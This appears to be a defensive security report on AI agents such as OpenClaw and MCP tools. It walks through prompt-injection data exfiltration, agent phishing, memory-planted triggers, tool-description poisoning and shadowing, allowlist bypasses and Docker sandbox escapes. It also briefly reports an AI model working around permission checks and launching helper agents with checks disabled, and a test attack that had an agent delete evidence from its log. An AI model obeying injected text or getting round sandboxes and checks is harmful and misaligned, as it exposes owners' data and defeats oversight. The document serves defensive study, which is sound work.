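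Rovo's page-opening tool accepted addresses that the model had composed. A safer tool would open only addresses exactly as the user typed them or a search engine returned them, so the model could not add data to them. The agent could not then use some ordinary websites, such as those that put a search term in the address.

Data can also leave without a tool call. Rovo displays images from addresses in the model's answer, and a browser normally requests each image as soon as the answer appears. Link previews carry the same risk, because many messaging apps fetch a linked page to show its title and picture. VPN Central's *OpenClaw prompt injection risks can turn AI agents into data exfiltration tools* warns that an OpenClaw reply could leak data this way before anyone clicks the link.

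A web request may leak data even when it is blocked. Before a program connects to a site, it looks up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS), and an attacker can run the server that answers. If the name contains stolen data, the lookup delivers that data to the attacker. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the SalesBleed weaknesses in Salesforce's Agentforce agents exposed customer records through DNS. An agent's firewall therefore has to restrict lookups as well as connections.

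Researchers and attackers are still finding new cases. On 5 December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described three related methods for stealing data, together called ReLeak.

The agent can also send the data in a message. Varonis gave its OpenClaw agent a mailbox of invented business records and fake passwords. An email from an outside Gmail address used the team lead's name and asked for access during a supposed emergency, and the agent replied with cloud keys and database passwords. Another email asked for the week's customer export, and the agent sent the details of 247 customers. Neither email contained anything hidden, so Varonis calls the method agent phishing to distinguish it from prompt injection.

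Both emails worked even when the agent's instruction file included a requirement to verify senders. The agent handled technical deception better, such as a malicious OAuth consent request, which it investigated and refused. Varonis recommends requiring a person's approval before an agent writes to a new address. That approval step would probably have stopped both leaks, but it would not help if the attacker had taken over a real colleague's account.

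### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, someone who writes the untrusted content may be able to get the agent to send them the private data. Removing any one prevents this kind of theft.

The imagined assistant has all three. It can read the owner's inbox and any file the shell can open. Strangers write many of the emails it reads, and its skill comes from a publisher it has no reason to trust. Data can leave through a message, a shell command or a link preview in a Telegram reply. Data may also leave through the calendar if adding a guest to an event makes the calendar service email an invitation.

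One option is to remove the private data. The Dutch data protection authority told people not to run OpenClaw on systems that hold sensitive data, according to The Hacker News' *New Attacks Trick OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). This does not suit an assistant that reads email, because the inbox contains private data and anyone who knows the address can send messages to it.

The owner therefore has to block the ways the assistant could send data out. The assistant can still check on the dentist's appointment if it can message only the owner, with link previews off, and cannot add guests to calendar events. Its shell needs network access only to the server it reads mail from. It could no longer answer emails by itself, though the owner could approve each reply. An email could still get it to delete files or enter a false appointment, since the trifecta concerns only data theft.

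Dividing the three abilities between sessions offers less protection if the sessions share a memory. Suppose one session reads strangers' emails but cannot send anything, while another handles the owner's finances and can send messages but never sees a stranger's email. A note saved in the first session can carry an attacker's instruction into the second. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one email plants an instruction in the agent's memory. The instruction stays inactive until the user discusses a subject such as money or health, and the agent then sends the information to the attacker. An owner who separates sessions therefore has to give each its own memory or treat every shared note as untrusted content.

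## The model's own decisions about which tool to call

A malicious email usually does little harm until the model turns it into a tool call. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the model as an "untrusted code generator", meaning that the software should check its output before acting on it. For each tool call, the model decides whether to call a tool, which one to call, and what arguments to pass. An attacker can influence any of these decisions, and a check on one often misses attacks on the others.

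### Three decisions about one appointment

Take the request about the dentist's appointment again, but suppose that an attacker has sent the owner an email that looks like the dentist's.

The email might say the practice will give the slot to someone else unless it gets a reply within the hour. If the assistant replies, it has made a tool call that the owner never asked for. The attacker can also prevent a call. If the email says the practice has already added the appointment to the owner's calendar, the model may skip that step and the owner may miss the appointment. The missing call is hard to notice afterwards, because a log of tool calls doesn't include calls the model skipped.

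Attackers can target the model's choice of tool when two tools can do the same job. Suppose the owner has also connected a free scheduling service through MCP, and its provider claims in the tool's description that it is more reliable than the ordinary calendar. The model may put the appointment there, and the provider then learns where the owner will be on Thursday.

Sometimes an attacker needs to change only a tool call's arguments. For example, an assistant might add an event to the right calendar but also copy a stranger's address from an email into the guest list. The call passes the schema check because the address is well formed, and it also passes a rule that permits the calendar tool.

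The tool's server can check for this. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) compares MCP servers that contain common mistakes to hardened versions that restrict the values of risky arguments and log the arguments of each call. A calendar server hardened this way could reject guests who are not in the owner's contacts. Its log would also show the stranger's address, while a log of tool names alone would look normal.

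Some attacks use only tool calls that look reasonable individually, so a filter that judges each call by itself would probably miss them. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) describes sequences in which legitimate tools bring in the attacker's text, read private data and send it out. It attributes the problem to the software that connects the tools, which doesn't isolate them from one another or limit their privileges to what they need.

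### Attacks through the tool catalogue

The model can choose only among tools described to it, so the software lists them in the context window. For each tool from an MCP server, the list includes a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, all written by the server's operator. Yang and colleagues point out that the model reads the description as trusted context. Someone who controls one server can therefore influence the model even if the owner never uses that server's tools.

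In tool poisoning, an attacker adds instructions to a tool description that otherwise looks normal. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark that tests the attack on real MCP servers, credits the security company Invariant Labs with naming it. An attacker can hide the instructions from human reviewers with invisible characters, as in a skill, or with lookalike letters. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) adds that an attacker can also put instructions in the schema, because each input has its own description. These descriptions affect the arguments the model writes. For example, the description of a "notes" field could tell the model to include the owner's recent messages.

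Instructions that work in an email often fail in a tool description. *MCPTox* reports that ordinary injection text succeeded far less often when it was moved into tool descriptions. One possible reason is that the model reads an email mid-task, while its next step is undecided, but reads tool descriptions as background. Attackers can still write text suited to descriptions, so a model's score on tests with malicious emails and web pages is poor evidence of how it handles poisoned tool descriptions.

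Because all tool descriptions share one context window, a poisoned description can also change how the model uses another server's tool. Researchers call this tool shadowing. Suppose the owner connects a weather service whose description includes an instruction to copy all outgoing email to a certain address "for delivery confirmation". The next time the assistant sends an email, it may copy in the attacker. The mail tool works correctly and the weather tool never runs, so a reviewer who examined only the tools that ran would miss the cause.

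Other poisoned tools cause harm when the agent calls them. *MCP-ITP* (2026) describes an earlier system, AutoMa-ITool, that automatically generates tools which lead the model to supply the wrong arguments or misread the results. For example, a currency tool with sound code might return the correct number, but the owner would get a wrong answer if the tool's description gave the wrong unit.

ToolHijacker, introduced in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025), writes tool descriptions that win selection. An agent with hundreds of tools cannot easily show them all to the model, so it chooses in two steps. A search program first retrieves the few tools whose descriptions best match the request, and the model then picks one of those. ToolHijacker writes a separate piece of text for each step and joins them:

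malicious description = *R* ⊕ *S*

The *R* piece of the text gets the tool retrieved, and the *S* piece gets the model to select it. The attacker optimises each piece separately because a single text that succeeds at both steps is harder to find. The attacker does not need access to the target agent and instead builds a stand-in with its own search program and model. One of the method's two versions calculates how changes in the wording affect the result, and the other does not.

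The imagined assistant has only a handful of tools, so it can show the model all of them, and only *S* would matter. Even crude text may then be enough. According to *MCPThreatHive*, researchers have shown that a note about priority in a tool's description can shift a model's choices towards the attacker's tool when a trusted alternative is available. *MalTool* (2026) points out that attackers also write names and descriptions to get people to install the tool.

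An attacker can also copy a trusted tool. In an example from *ETDI* (2025), a malicious server offers a document scanner with the same name, description, schema and claimed maker as the real one. The user's software finds both, and MCP has no built-in way to verify which is genuine. *ETDI* also calls this "tool poisoning", though most researchers use the term for planted instructions. The paper proposes strengthening tool definitions with OAuth so that software can check where a tool came from. That would expose the copy, but a verified publisher could still exaggerate what its tool does in the description.

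Reviewing the catalogue once is not enough, because MCP has no version pinning for tool descriptions. An agent can save a hash of every name, description and schema, and ask the owner again when one changes. It can also reduce shadowing by loading only the servers that a task needs. For example, the weather service's description does not need to be in the context window while the assistant writes an email.

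### How often current models obey planted instructions

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Two older benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, established this kind of measurement for agents that use tools. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) notes that AgentDojo also measures how well an agent still does its ordinary work.

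The largest set of human attacks comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Its 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and the attack also met a test of concealment. About 3.2% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models. Participants could see the whole conversation and adjust their attacks to the model's responses, whereas a stranger who emails the imagined assistant normally sees much less.

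Gray Swan, the security company that runs the competitions, also turns the attacks into a benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes a version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. These attacks are fixed, so they do not adapt to the model under test.

The first five rows of the table come from that system card. The GPT-5.6 figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures in one article and the Opus 4.8 figures in a later one.

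| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan's fixed attacks | 1, 10, 15 | 0.1%, 0.7%, 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's fixed attacks | 1, 10, 15 | 0.4%, 3.6%, 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's fixed attacks | 1, 10, 15 | 0.6%, 4.9%, 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan's fixed attacks | 15 | 9.2% |
| Most other companies' models | Gray Swan's fixed attacks | 15 | 24% to 53% |
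| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna | OpenAI's own indirect injection tests | Average per attempt | 3.77%, 3.32%, 2.94% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacker, coding | 1 | 7.03% (2.09% with safeguards) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Repeated attempts, screen control | 1, 200 | 17.8%, 78.6% (57.1% at 200 with safeguards) |

These rates are not directly comparable. Fixed attacks test whether a model resists known tricks, but a determined attacker will write new ones. Anthropic also reports the benchmark only for models that were not targets in the competitions, because attackers often tailor their attacks to a target model, which then scores worse. This makes the comparison among the listed models fairer, but none of them faced attacks written specifically for it.

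Attack success rates depend heavily on the benchmark's composition. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts as 2.0%, and the September system card gives 4.8%. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks in between, which probably explains most of the difference. It had also begun to include answers from an older model, Opus 4.8, which takes over when a safety filter blocks a request. This happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs. Attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered and four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered itself, too few to show whether one model is more resistant.

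The rate also depends on the type of task. For Fable 5.1, the rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% when the model controlled a screen with a mouse and keyboard, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for ordinary tool use. The imagined assistant mostly makes ordinary tool calls, so the 0.0% figure is more relevant to its owner than the overall 1.0%. An owner who picks a different company's model may face a much higher risk with the same tools.

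If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be:

P(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For Opus 4.6, with *p* = 0.178, this formula reaches 79% after eight attempts. The measured rate took 200 attempts to reach that level, which suggests that some scenarios are easy to attack and others very hard, a difference that a single average doesn't show. An attacker who finds an easy scenario can keep using it.

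Low success rates also add up across victims. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. At 0.1% per attempt, about one of those agents would follow the email's instructions, if real emails worked as well as the benchmark's attacks. Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try, its true failure rate could still be up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence.

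GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks that OpenAI's automated attacker generated and 3.77% of the indirect ones. The two sets of tests differ, so the ratio isn't exact, but a company that quotes only the direct figure would mislead owners of email assistants.

Newer models have appeared since these tests, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Testing is also moving from models to whole products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week contest, run by Gray Swan, in which the public attacks production agent software. Its results should be more useful to an owner than tests of a model alone, because they also reflect the software's own checks.

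### Training, approval or a fixed plan

Everyone in this debate wants models that resist injection better. They disagree about how much an owner should rely on the model, and about what should stop a bad tool call when the model fails.

Training has made models much more resistant to prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacks its own models to evaluate them. One method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, generates many attacks, discards the failures and develops the promising ones until one works. SecurityWeek reported that its success rate in an email scenario fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. That is still far too high for an assistant that reads strangers' email, but results from the latest Claude models suggest that developers can reduce the rate much further, at least for attacks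 that do not adapt.

The competition also supports training as a defense, since robustness depended more on a model's family and how its developer trained it than on its general ability. But it also exposed a weakness of relying on training. Attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on other models between 44% and 81% of the time, so one attack can affect many products.

Training requires no extra effort from the owner, but a model trained to distrust outside text may sometimes ignore instructions the owner wants it to follow, such as those in a shared to-do list. Training also doesn't guarantee protection. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Chen and colleagues argue that the decisive controls are in the architecture around the model, and compare an agent to a partly trusted human delegate. It makes sense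 to limit such a delegate's authority and prepare to undo their mistakes.

Many products add filters to a trained model. Claude Code's default mode combines software that looks for injected instructions in tool results with a classifier that blocks dangerous calls. Anthropic says an attacker would have to defeat both. The combination helps most if the two fail for different reasons, but text that disguises a harmful request as a normal part of the task might get past both. Safeguards cut single-attempt attack success against Opus 4.8 by about 70%, but cut attack success after 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 by only 27%. The models and tasks differed, but filters may well help less against an attacker who can keep trying.

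#### Asking the user

User approval leaves the decision to the owner, who knows what they want. Google includes a user confirmation step among Gemini's defences, alongside classifiers and the removal of suspicious links. If the imagined assistant had to show its owner the stranger on the guest list before saving the event, the owner could say no. They could do so whatever the email said, provided they read the request.

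Approval requests can become so frequent that people stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. An assistant that asks 30 times a day produces almost 11,000 requests a year. If one of them is hostile, the user will already be in the habit of clicking "yes" after thousands of harmless ones. More prompts can therefore make approval a weaker safeguard, and they also make the assistant less useful to people who wanted it to free up their time.

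The prompt should show the owner the actual recipient, file or command, because injected text can also affect a summary written by the model. The owner cannot count on the agent's replies to reveal a problem, since every successful attack in the competition had to pass a concealment test. Even the exact arguments may not help an owner who does not understand a long shell command.

The approval setting also has to be one the model cannot change, as the AgentForger attack on ChatGPT showed. Agents sometimes bypass such controls even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, found rare cases in which it worked around broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it launched helper agents with the checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish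 the user's task.

#### Deciding before reading

CaMeL is a research design that separates reasoning from execution. It takes further the idea of reading outside text in a separate run of the model. For the dentist's appointment, it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model sees the owner's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the dentist's latest message, extracts the answer and the date, and adds an event if the answer is yes.
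2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the answer and the date.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each value came from and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

The attacker's email can no longer determine which tool the assistant calls, because the planning model chose the tool before anyone opened the email. The email can still affect whether the assistant adds an event, but only through the yes-or-no answer the plan already allows for. It can also affect the tool's arguments, so the rules have to cover those. One rule might let the assistant put a date from an email in the calendar but never add an address from an email as a guest.

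PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions FIDES, a related design from Microsoft that uses information-flow control. Such a system labels data by its source and sensitivity and blocks any call that would break a rule about those labels. It requires both correct labels and well-written rules.

These designs lose the most usefulness on open-ended requests. If the owner says "do whatever the landlord's email asks", nobody can set the plan before reading the email. The software then has to refuse, ask the owner or write a new plan based on the landlord's text. Asking brings back approval fatigue, and a new plan again lets the email influence which tools the software calls.

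The email can still supply a false date, as with any separate reading run. The tool catalogue is another gap, because the planning model needs descriptions of the available tools. If a description comes from an untrusted server and is poisoned, it can shape the plan before the protection begins. The owner still needs to control which servers are in the catalogue.

Simpler controls outside the model interfere less with the agent's work but also prevent fewer attacks. Jamshidi and colleagues tested OpenClaw with rules on actions and filters on execution, but without a fixed plan. The controls lowered the probability of compromise by 0.10. The score for useful work fell from 0.93 to 0.89, and the typical delay rose from 420 to 468 milliseconds. These drawbacks are small, but the starting probability of compromise was 0.24 with a single agent, so a reduction of 0.10 would still leave many successful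 attacks.

They also found that the rule for combining several agents can matter more than the filters. When the system acted if any one of seven agents proposed an action, the probability of compromise rose to 0.86. Seven independent agents, each with a 0.24 chance of being compromised, would give almost the same number (1 − 0.76⁷, or about 0.85). Requiring a majority to agree should help. With three independent agents, the probability is 0.56 if any one can trigger an action and about 0.15 if two must agree. For real agents, the probability under majority rule would be higher than 0.15, because an attack that fools one model often fools others.

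The imagined assistant's owner can use different remedies for different tasks. Checking for an appointment and many other chores are predictable enough for a fixed plan. For open-ended requests, the owner could start with a well-trained model, load only the tools each request needs, and require approval only for actions that are hard to undo or that send data to someone new. The owner might then get two or three approval prompts a day instead of thirty, few enough that they may actually read them.

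## Shell commands, files and the sandbox

When the imagined assistant searches its owner's email, the model writes a shell command and a process on the owner's machine handles it. Suwansathit and colleagues divide OpenClaw's handling of the command into three phases: checking its text against the exec allowlist, looking up the owner's approval, and running it in a Docker container or directly on the machine.

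The first two phases decide whether a command should run, and the third determines how much harm it can do if that decision was wrong. All three can fail, and an attacker with a stolen gateway token could at one time rewrite the stored approvals. Of the 470 OpenClaw advisories, 77 concern the command policy, 69 concern the step that passes tool calls to files, browsers and other tools, and 39 concern the container. Together these are about two-fifths of the total.

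### How the allowlist misread commands

Before a shell runs a command, it joins continued lines, splits the text into words and replaces some parts with other text, such as the output of another command. Each program then interprets its own options. OpenClaw's allowlist was designed to predict the result of these steps from the command's text alone. In February 2026, OpenClaw fixed three flaws in which the prediction was wrong.

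The first involved continued lines. When a line ends in a backslash, the shell removes the backslash and the line break and joins the line to the next one. Inside quotation marks, OpenClaw's checker treated the same characters as an ordinary escaped character. An attacker could split a hidden command across two lines, and the checker would treat it as harmless quoted text while the shell joined the pieces and ran the command. OpenClaw now treats any command with such a break as one it cannot analyse, so the allowlist no longer lets it through.

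BusyBox and Toybox caused a different problem. Each packs many standard tools into a single program, and the first argument selects the tool, which may be a shell. When an owner chose to always allow a command, OpenClaw saved the location of the program that ran it. For some programs that only start other programs, it saved the program they started instead, but it did not recognize BusyBox and Toybox as programs of this kind. An owner who always allowed one harmless command through BusyBox's shell therefore also approved anything else that shell could run. The fix added a module that looks for the program being started. If BusyBox is running something other than a shell, OpenClaw now saves no lasting approval.

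The third flaw concerned abbreviated options. OpenClaw let the agent use simple tools such as `sort` without approval, as long as the command avoided certain options. One `sort` option specifies another program to run, and OpenClaw blocked that option only by its full name. The GNU versions of these tools, which are standard on Linux, also accept a shortened name if only one option matches it, so OpenClaw allowed commands that used the shortened name without approval. OpenClaw now expands abbreviations before checking them and rejects any option that is unknown or ambiguous.

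Adding the shortened name to the blocked list would have stopped only that spelling. A complete list would need every abbreviation of every dangerous option, every program that can start another, and every way of writing a command that the shell reads differently from the checker. It would also need updating whenever one of those programs changed. Attackers also got around the allowlist through environment variables, settings that programs read when they start and that need not appear in the command. Advisories about the command policy rose from 46 in the February count to 77 in mid-April, although the total for the project grew faster.

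Rejecting any command the checker does not recognise is a better rule, because a gap in its coverage then causes an extra approval request instead of a break-in. But this rule does not help when the checker recognises a command and misinterprets it, as it did with continued lines.

Suwansathit and colleagues suggest that the software either work out what the shell will actually do or, for allowlisted commands, bypass the shell and start the program directly with a fixed list of arguments. Bypassing the shell would have prevented the flaw with continued lines, but it would not have been enough to prevent the other two, because BusyBox and `sort` interpret their arguments themselves.

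Replacing the shell with a narrower tool would help more. The imagined assistant uses its shell to search email, so the owner could instead give it a tool that accepts only a search term and passes it to one fixed program as data. The model would then control the search term, but not which program runs or with which options. However, the assistant could no longer do odd jobs on the computer, which is a large part of the appeal of agents like OpenClaw.

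### Files outside the folder, addresses inside the network

Tools that read files or fetch web pages have similar problems even if they never use a shell. Suwansathit and colleagues examined 30 advisories about OpenClaw's handling of files and processes. Eight involved path traversal, in which a file path leads outside the folder it is supposed to stay in.

Suppose the assistant may write only to its own workspace, and the software checks that each path starts with the workspace's name before saving a file. The path can still lead outside the workspace if it contains two dots, which mean "the folder above", or a symbolic link, which is a folder entry that redirects to another location. If the software checks the path before resolving the dots and links, it may approve a write to a file elsewhere, such as the owner's SSH keys. Archives often cause this problem because an attacker can put a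 link inside one, and the software may follow it while unpacking the other files.

The software should find a path's real location before checking it. A brief gap remains if another command can replace a folder with a link between the check and the write. The operating system is better placed to close that gap because it both follows the path and opens the file. A sandbox can enforce the limit at that level, but only for operations inside it. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a sandbox doesn't help if the tool dispatcher resolves a path outside it.

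Seven more advisories concern server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a program to send a request to an address the attacker cannot reach. An agent on a home or office network may be able to reach the router's settings page or an internal database. On a rented cloud server, it may also reach a service that gives login credentials to programs on that machine. An attacker might only need to get the agent to open a link.

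OpenClaw had a guard that blocked internal addresses, but it missed some ways of writing them. For example, it did not block an internal IPv4 address written inside an IPv6 address, although the request still went to the same machine. A more reliable guard converts every address to a standard form and checks the one the program is about to connect to. It has to check again after each redirect, because a public site can redirect the agent to an internal address.

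The other 15 advisories described two kinds of flaw. In seven, OpenClaw set aside memory for data before checking its size, so an oversized input could exhaust the memory. In eight, unfiltered text ended up in the files that tell the operating system which background services or scheduled tasks to run. That text could become a command that the computer runs later, outside the agent and its controls. Suwansathit and colleagues describe these 30 flaws by type and do not list the individual fixes.

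They attribute all 30 to missing validation between the input and the privileged operation. That is slightly misleading for the path and address flaws, because OpenClaw did have checks. As with the allowlist, OpenClaw checked one form of the data and the operating system acted on another. A reviewer who finds a check therefore also needs to see what happens to the value afterwards.

Browser tools accounted for another ten advisories, six of them high severity. Some tools did not require authentication on the connection that controls the agent's browser, so anyone who could reach that connection could use the browser and any sites where it was logged in.

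### Settings that removed the container

A container can limit the damage even if all the earlier checks fail. It gives the commands inside it a separate view of the computer's files and network. The degree of separation depends on the settings used to create the container, and OpenClaw passed several of these to Docker without checking them.

| Setting | Normal use | Effect of a hostile value |
|---|---|---|
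| Shared folders | Give the container the files it needs | Exposes the computer's system files or Docker's control socket |
| Network mode | Connects the container to a network | Puts the container on the computer's own network |
| Security profiles | Restrict what programs can ask of the operating system | Turns the restrictions off |

The control socket is the connection through which programs give Docker instructions. Docker normally has administrator powers, so a command that reaches the socket from inside the container can make Docker create a second container with access to the whole disk. The attacker can then leave the sandbox without finding any flaw in Docker.

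OpenClaw's developers had assumed that these settings came from a trusted operator. But the settings could also come from a malicious plug-in, an altered configuration file, or an agent session with permission to change the configuration. In that last case, an injected instruction could get the agent to remove its own sandbox.

OpenClaw fixed the flaw in February 2026 with a new 208-line module that checks shared folders before Docker creates the container. The module blocks a list of system folders, the control socket, and any folder that contains them. It simplifies each path before comparing it with the list, and follows links where necessary.

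The whole change added 691 lines of code and removed six, whereas most of the fixes to channel adapters removed code. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw had not enforced any isolation itself and had relied on Docker's defaults. Those defaults protected owners who had turned on the sandbox, but only until someone changed a setting, so a test of the sandbox with its default settings would have missed the problem.

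The new check is also a blocklist. The version that Suwansathit and colleagues print blocks the administrator's home folder but not those of ordinary users, where a personal assistant's owner is likely to keep SSH keys and private documents. Allowing only the workspace and a few folders the owner has chosen would be safer. Suwansathit and colleagues also recommend giving containers no network access by default and refusing any setting that turns off the security profiles.

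A container also needs protection from outside access. Another OpenClaw advisory describes a remote-desktop connection to the sandbox that required no password, so anyone who could reach it over the network could see and control the sandbox's screen.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, from May 2026, argues that agents should borrow their defences from operating systems. It compares the model to an untrusted user and the agent runtime to the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to everything else. Tools correspond to the fixed requests that programs make to the kernel, skills to programs, and the context window to memory. A kernel enforces its limits whatever the user does, but an agent's security rules are often instructions to the model or checks in code with the same privileges as the tools.

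The researchers tested four agents. OpenClaw represented full-featured assistants. IronClaw is a similar agent written in Rust, with security as its main aim. Nanobot keeps its core loop under 6,000 lines to make it easier to review. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

The researchers tried 16 attacks. In eleven, the attacker could already message the agent, and in the other five, the attacker had written a skill that the agent installed. Every test began from the same saved state of a virtual machine. A monitor in the operating system recorded what the agent did, so the results did not depend on the agent's own account. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. The researchers mostly used the recommended default settings, but they turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default. The table shows how many of the applicable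 attacks succeeded against each agent.

| Protection tested | Example of an attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools | A skill downloads and runs more code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users and skills | One user obtains another's secret | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox | The agent reveals a password stored on the computer | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
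| Network filtering | The agent messages someone at the attacker's request | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protected logs | The agent deletes evidence from its log | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

OpenClaw had no sandbox by default, and all five sandbox attacks worked. Its security audit had a weakness much like the allowlist's. The audit searched skills for a function that runs text as code, but detected the function only when the brackets were on the same line as its name.

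IronClaw runs its tools in WebAssembly, which confines a program to what the runtime gives it, but this confinement does not cover tools that IronClaw reaches through MCP servers. An attacker could still get IronClaw to change its own configuration. Nanobot's sandbox stopped every attack in its category, but Nanobot had no network filtering, and a skill could overwrite its memory files.

NemoClaw's container protected the owner's passwords and the agent's program files, and its network filter blocked unapproved websites. But the agent inside was still OpenClaw, and all five attacks on the separation of users and skills succeeded. Wrapping an agent this way can protect the computer, but it can't easily keep users' data separate when the agent itself mixes it.

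Two attacks worked on all four agents. One obtained another user's secret, and the other got the agent to message someone the attacker chose. The first matters a lot to an office that shares one agent, but hardly matters to the imagined assistant, which has only one user. The second matters to any owner whose agent can send messages.

The researchers report that IronClaw was open to only seven attacks. Nanobot was also open to seven, although more of the attacks applied to it. Nanobot would probably have done worse with its default settings, which leave its sandbox off.

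All 16 attacks on OpenClaw succeeded in the main tests, but that result depends partly on the model. Those tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model that rarely resisted them. When the researchers repeated the attacks with other models, 11 succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine with Gemini 2.5 Flash and five with GPT-5.5. They did not tailor these attacks to the other models, so a persistent attacker would probably do better. Still, the results fit poorly with the researchers' claim that their attacks do not depend on the model's resistance to injection.

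The IronClaw results support their argument better. Four of the five sandbox attacks failed with every model, including Qwen3.5, because the software blocked them. GPT-5.5 stopped only one of the seven attacks that had worked before. An owner who relies on a sandbox can therefore change models with less risk than one who relies on the model to refuse.

The researchers reported the weaknesses to all four projects, but the paper does not mention any fixes. They also point out that each agent had protections that others lacked, so combining these protections would improve security without new research.

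### Sandbox defaults in late 2026

Those tests used an April version of OpenClaw. The Register reports that version 2.0, released in August, still did not turn on the sandbox automatically. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that the installer now stops if a network installation would expose OpenClaw without authentication. The release also lets several people share a session, but its developers warn that the sharing controls are not a security boundary. People who do not trust each other should therefore use separate installations.

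The two leading coding agents have different sandbox defaults. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on (Claude Code Docs, *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*), while OpenAI's Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default (Brethof AI, *Codex review*). Brethof AI is a small review site that tested Codex only on Linux, so the default may differ on other systems. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes file and network limits that users can set on macOS, Linux and Windows.

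Turning on Claude Code's sandbox does not block everything an owner might expect:

| What a sandboxed command tries to do | Default in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| Write files | Only in the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, with some protected files excluded |
| Read files | Most of the computer, including SSH keys and cloud credentials |
| Connect to the internet | Only through a proxy that checks a list of permitted sites, which starts empty |
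| Read environment variables | All those that Claude Code has, including any secrets |

A command can therefore read a key but has no approved site to send it to. This protection weakens as the user permits more sites, because some accept uploads from anyone. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) warns that a list of permitted domains does not control what data goes to them. Blocking access to the credentials as well is safer, and Claude Code's settings allow this.

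Claude Code sandboxes only shell commands. Its tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. If a user blocks a folder only in the sandbox settings, the file-reading tool can still read the files in it. On Windows, commands run without a sandbox unless the user runs Claude Code inside WSL2, a Linux system within Windows.

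These defaults exist partly for convenience. A sandbox can break ordinary work when a command needs another folder or website, and people who often run into this may turn the sandbox off. But a sandbox can also reduce approval fatigue. Claude Code, for example, has an optional mode that runs sandboxed commands without asking. This mode is only as safe as the sandbox's limits, because nobody reviews the commands first.

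A sandbox must also fail safely when it cannot start. The GitHub Copilot app's local sandbox is off by default too, but GitHub (2026) says that once a user turns it on, the shell stops with an error if the operating system cannot enforce the limits. If the shell ran the command anyway, the user would wrongly believe that the sandbox was working.

Another option is to keep the sandbox separate from the agent. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that run every command from Claude Code, Codex or Pi in a Linux sandbox with access only to chosen folders and sites. One uses WebAssembly, another uses Apple's containers and the third uses a virtual machine. Since all three work with the same agents, a user could change agents and keep the same limits.

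The imagined assistant's shell needs only the mail program, a temporary folder and a connection to the mail server in its sandbox. The owner should keep the assistant's configuration, saved approvals and logs outside the sandbox, where no command can change them.

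## How separate weaknesses combine into one attack

An attacker usually needs several weaknesses in a row to get from a stranger's email to the owner's files. Each weakness may look minor to the programmer who maintains that part of the system, because it causes harm only when another part fails too.

### The six stages

Suwansathit and colleagues describe such attacks with a kill chain, a list of the stages an attack goes through:

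1. Initial access: the attacker gets hostile content into the system, for example in a message, a skill or a webhook.
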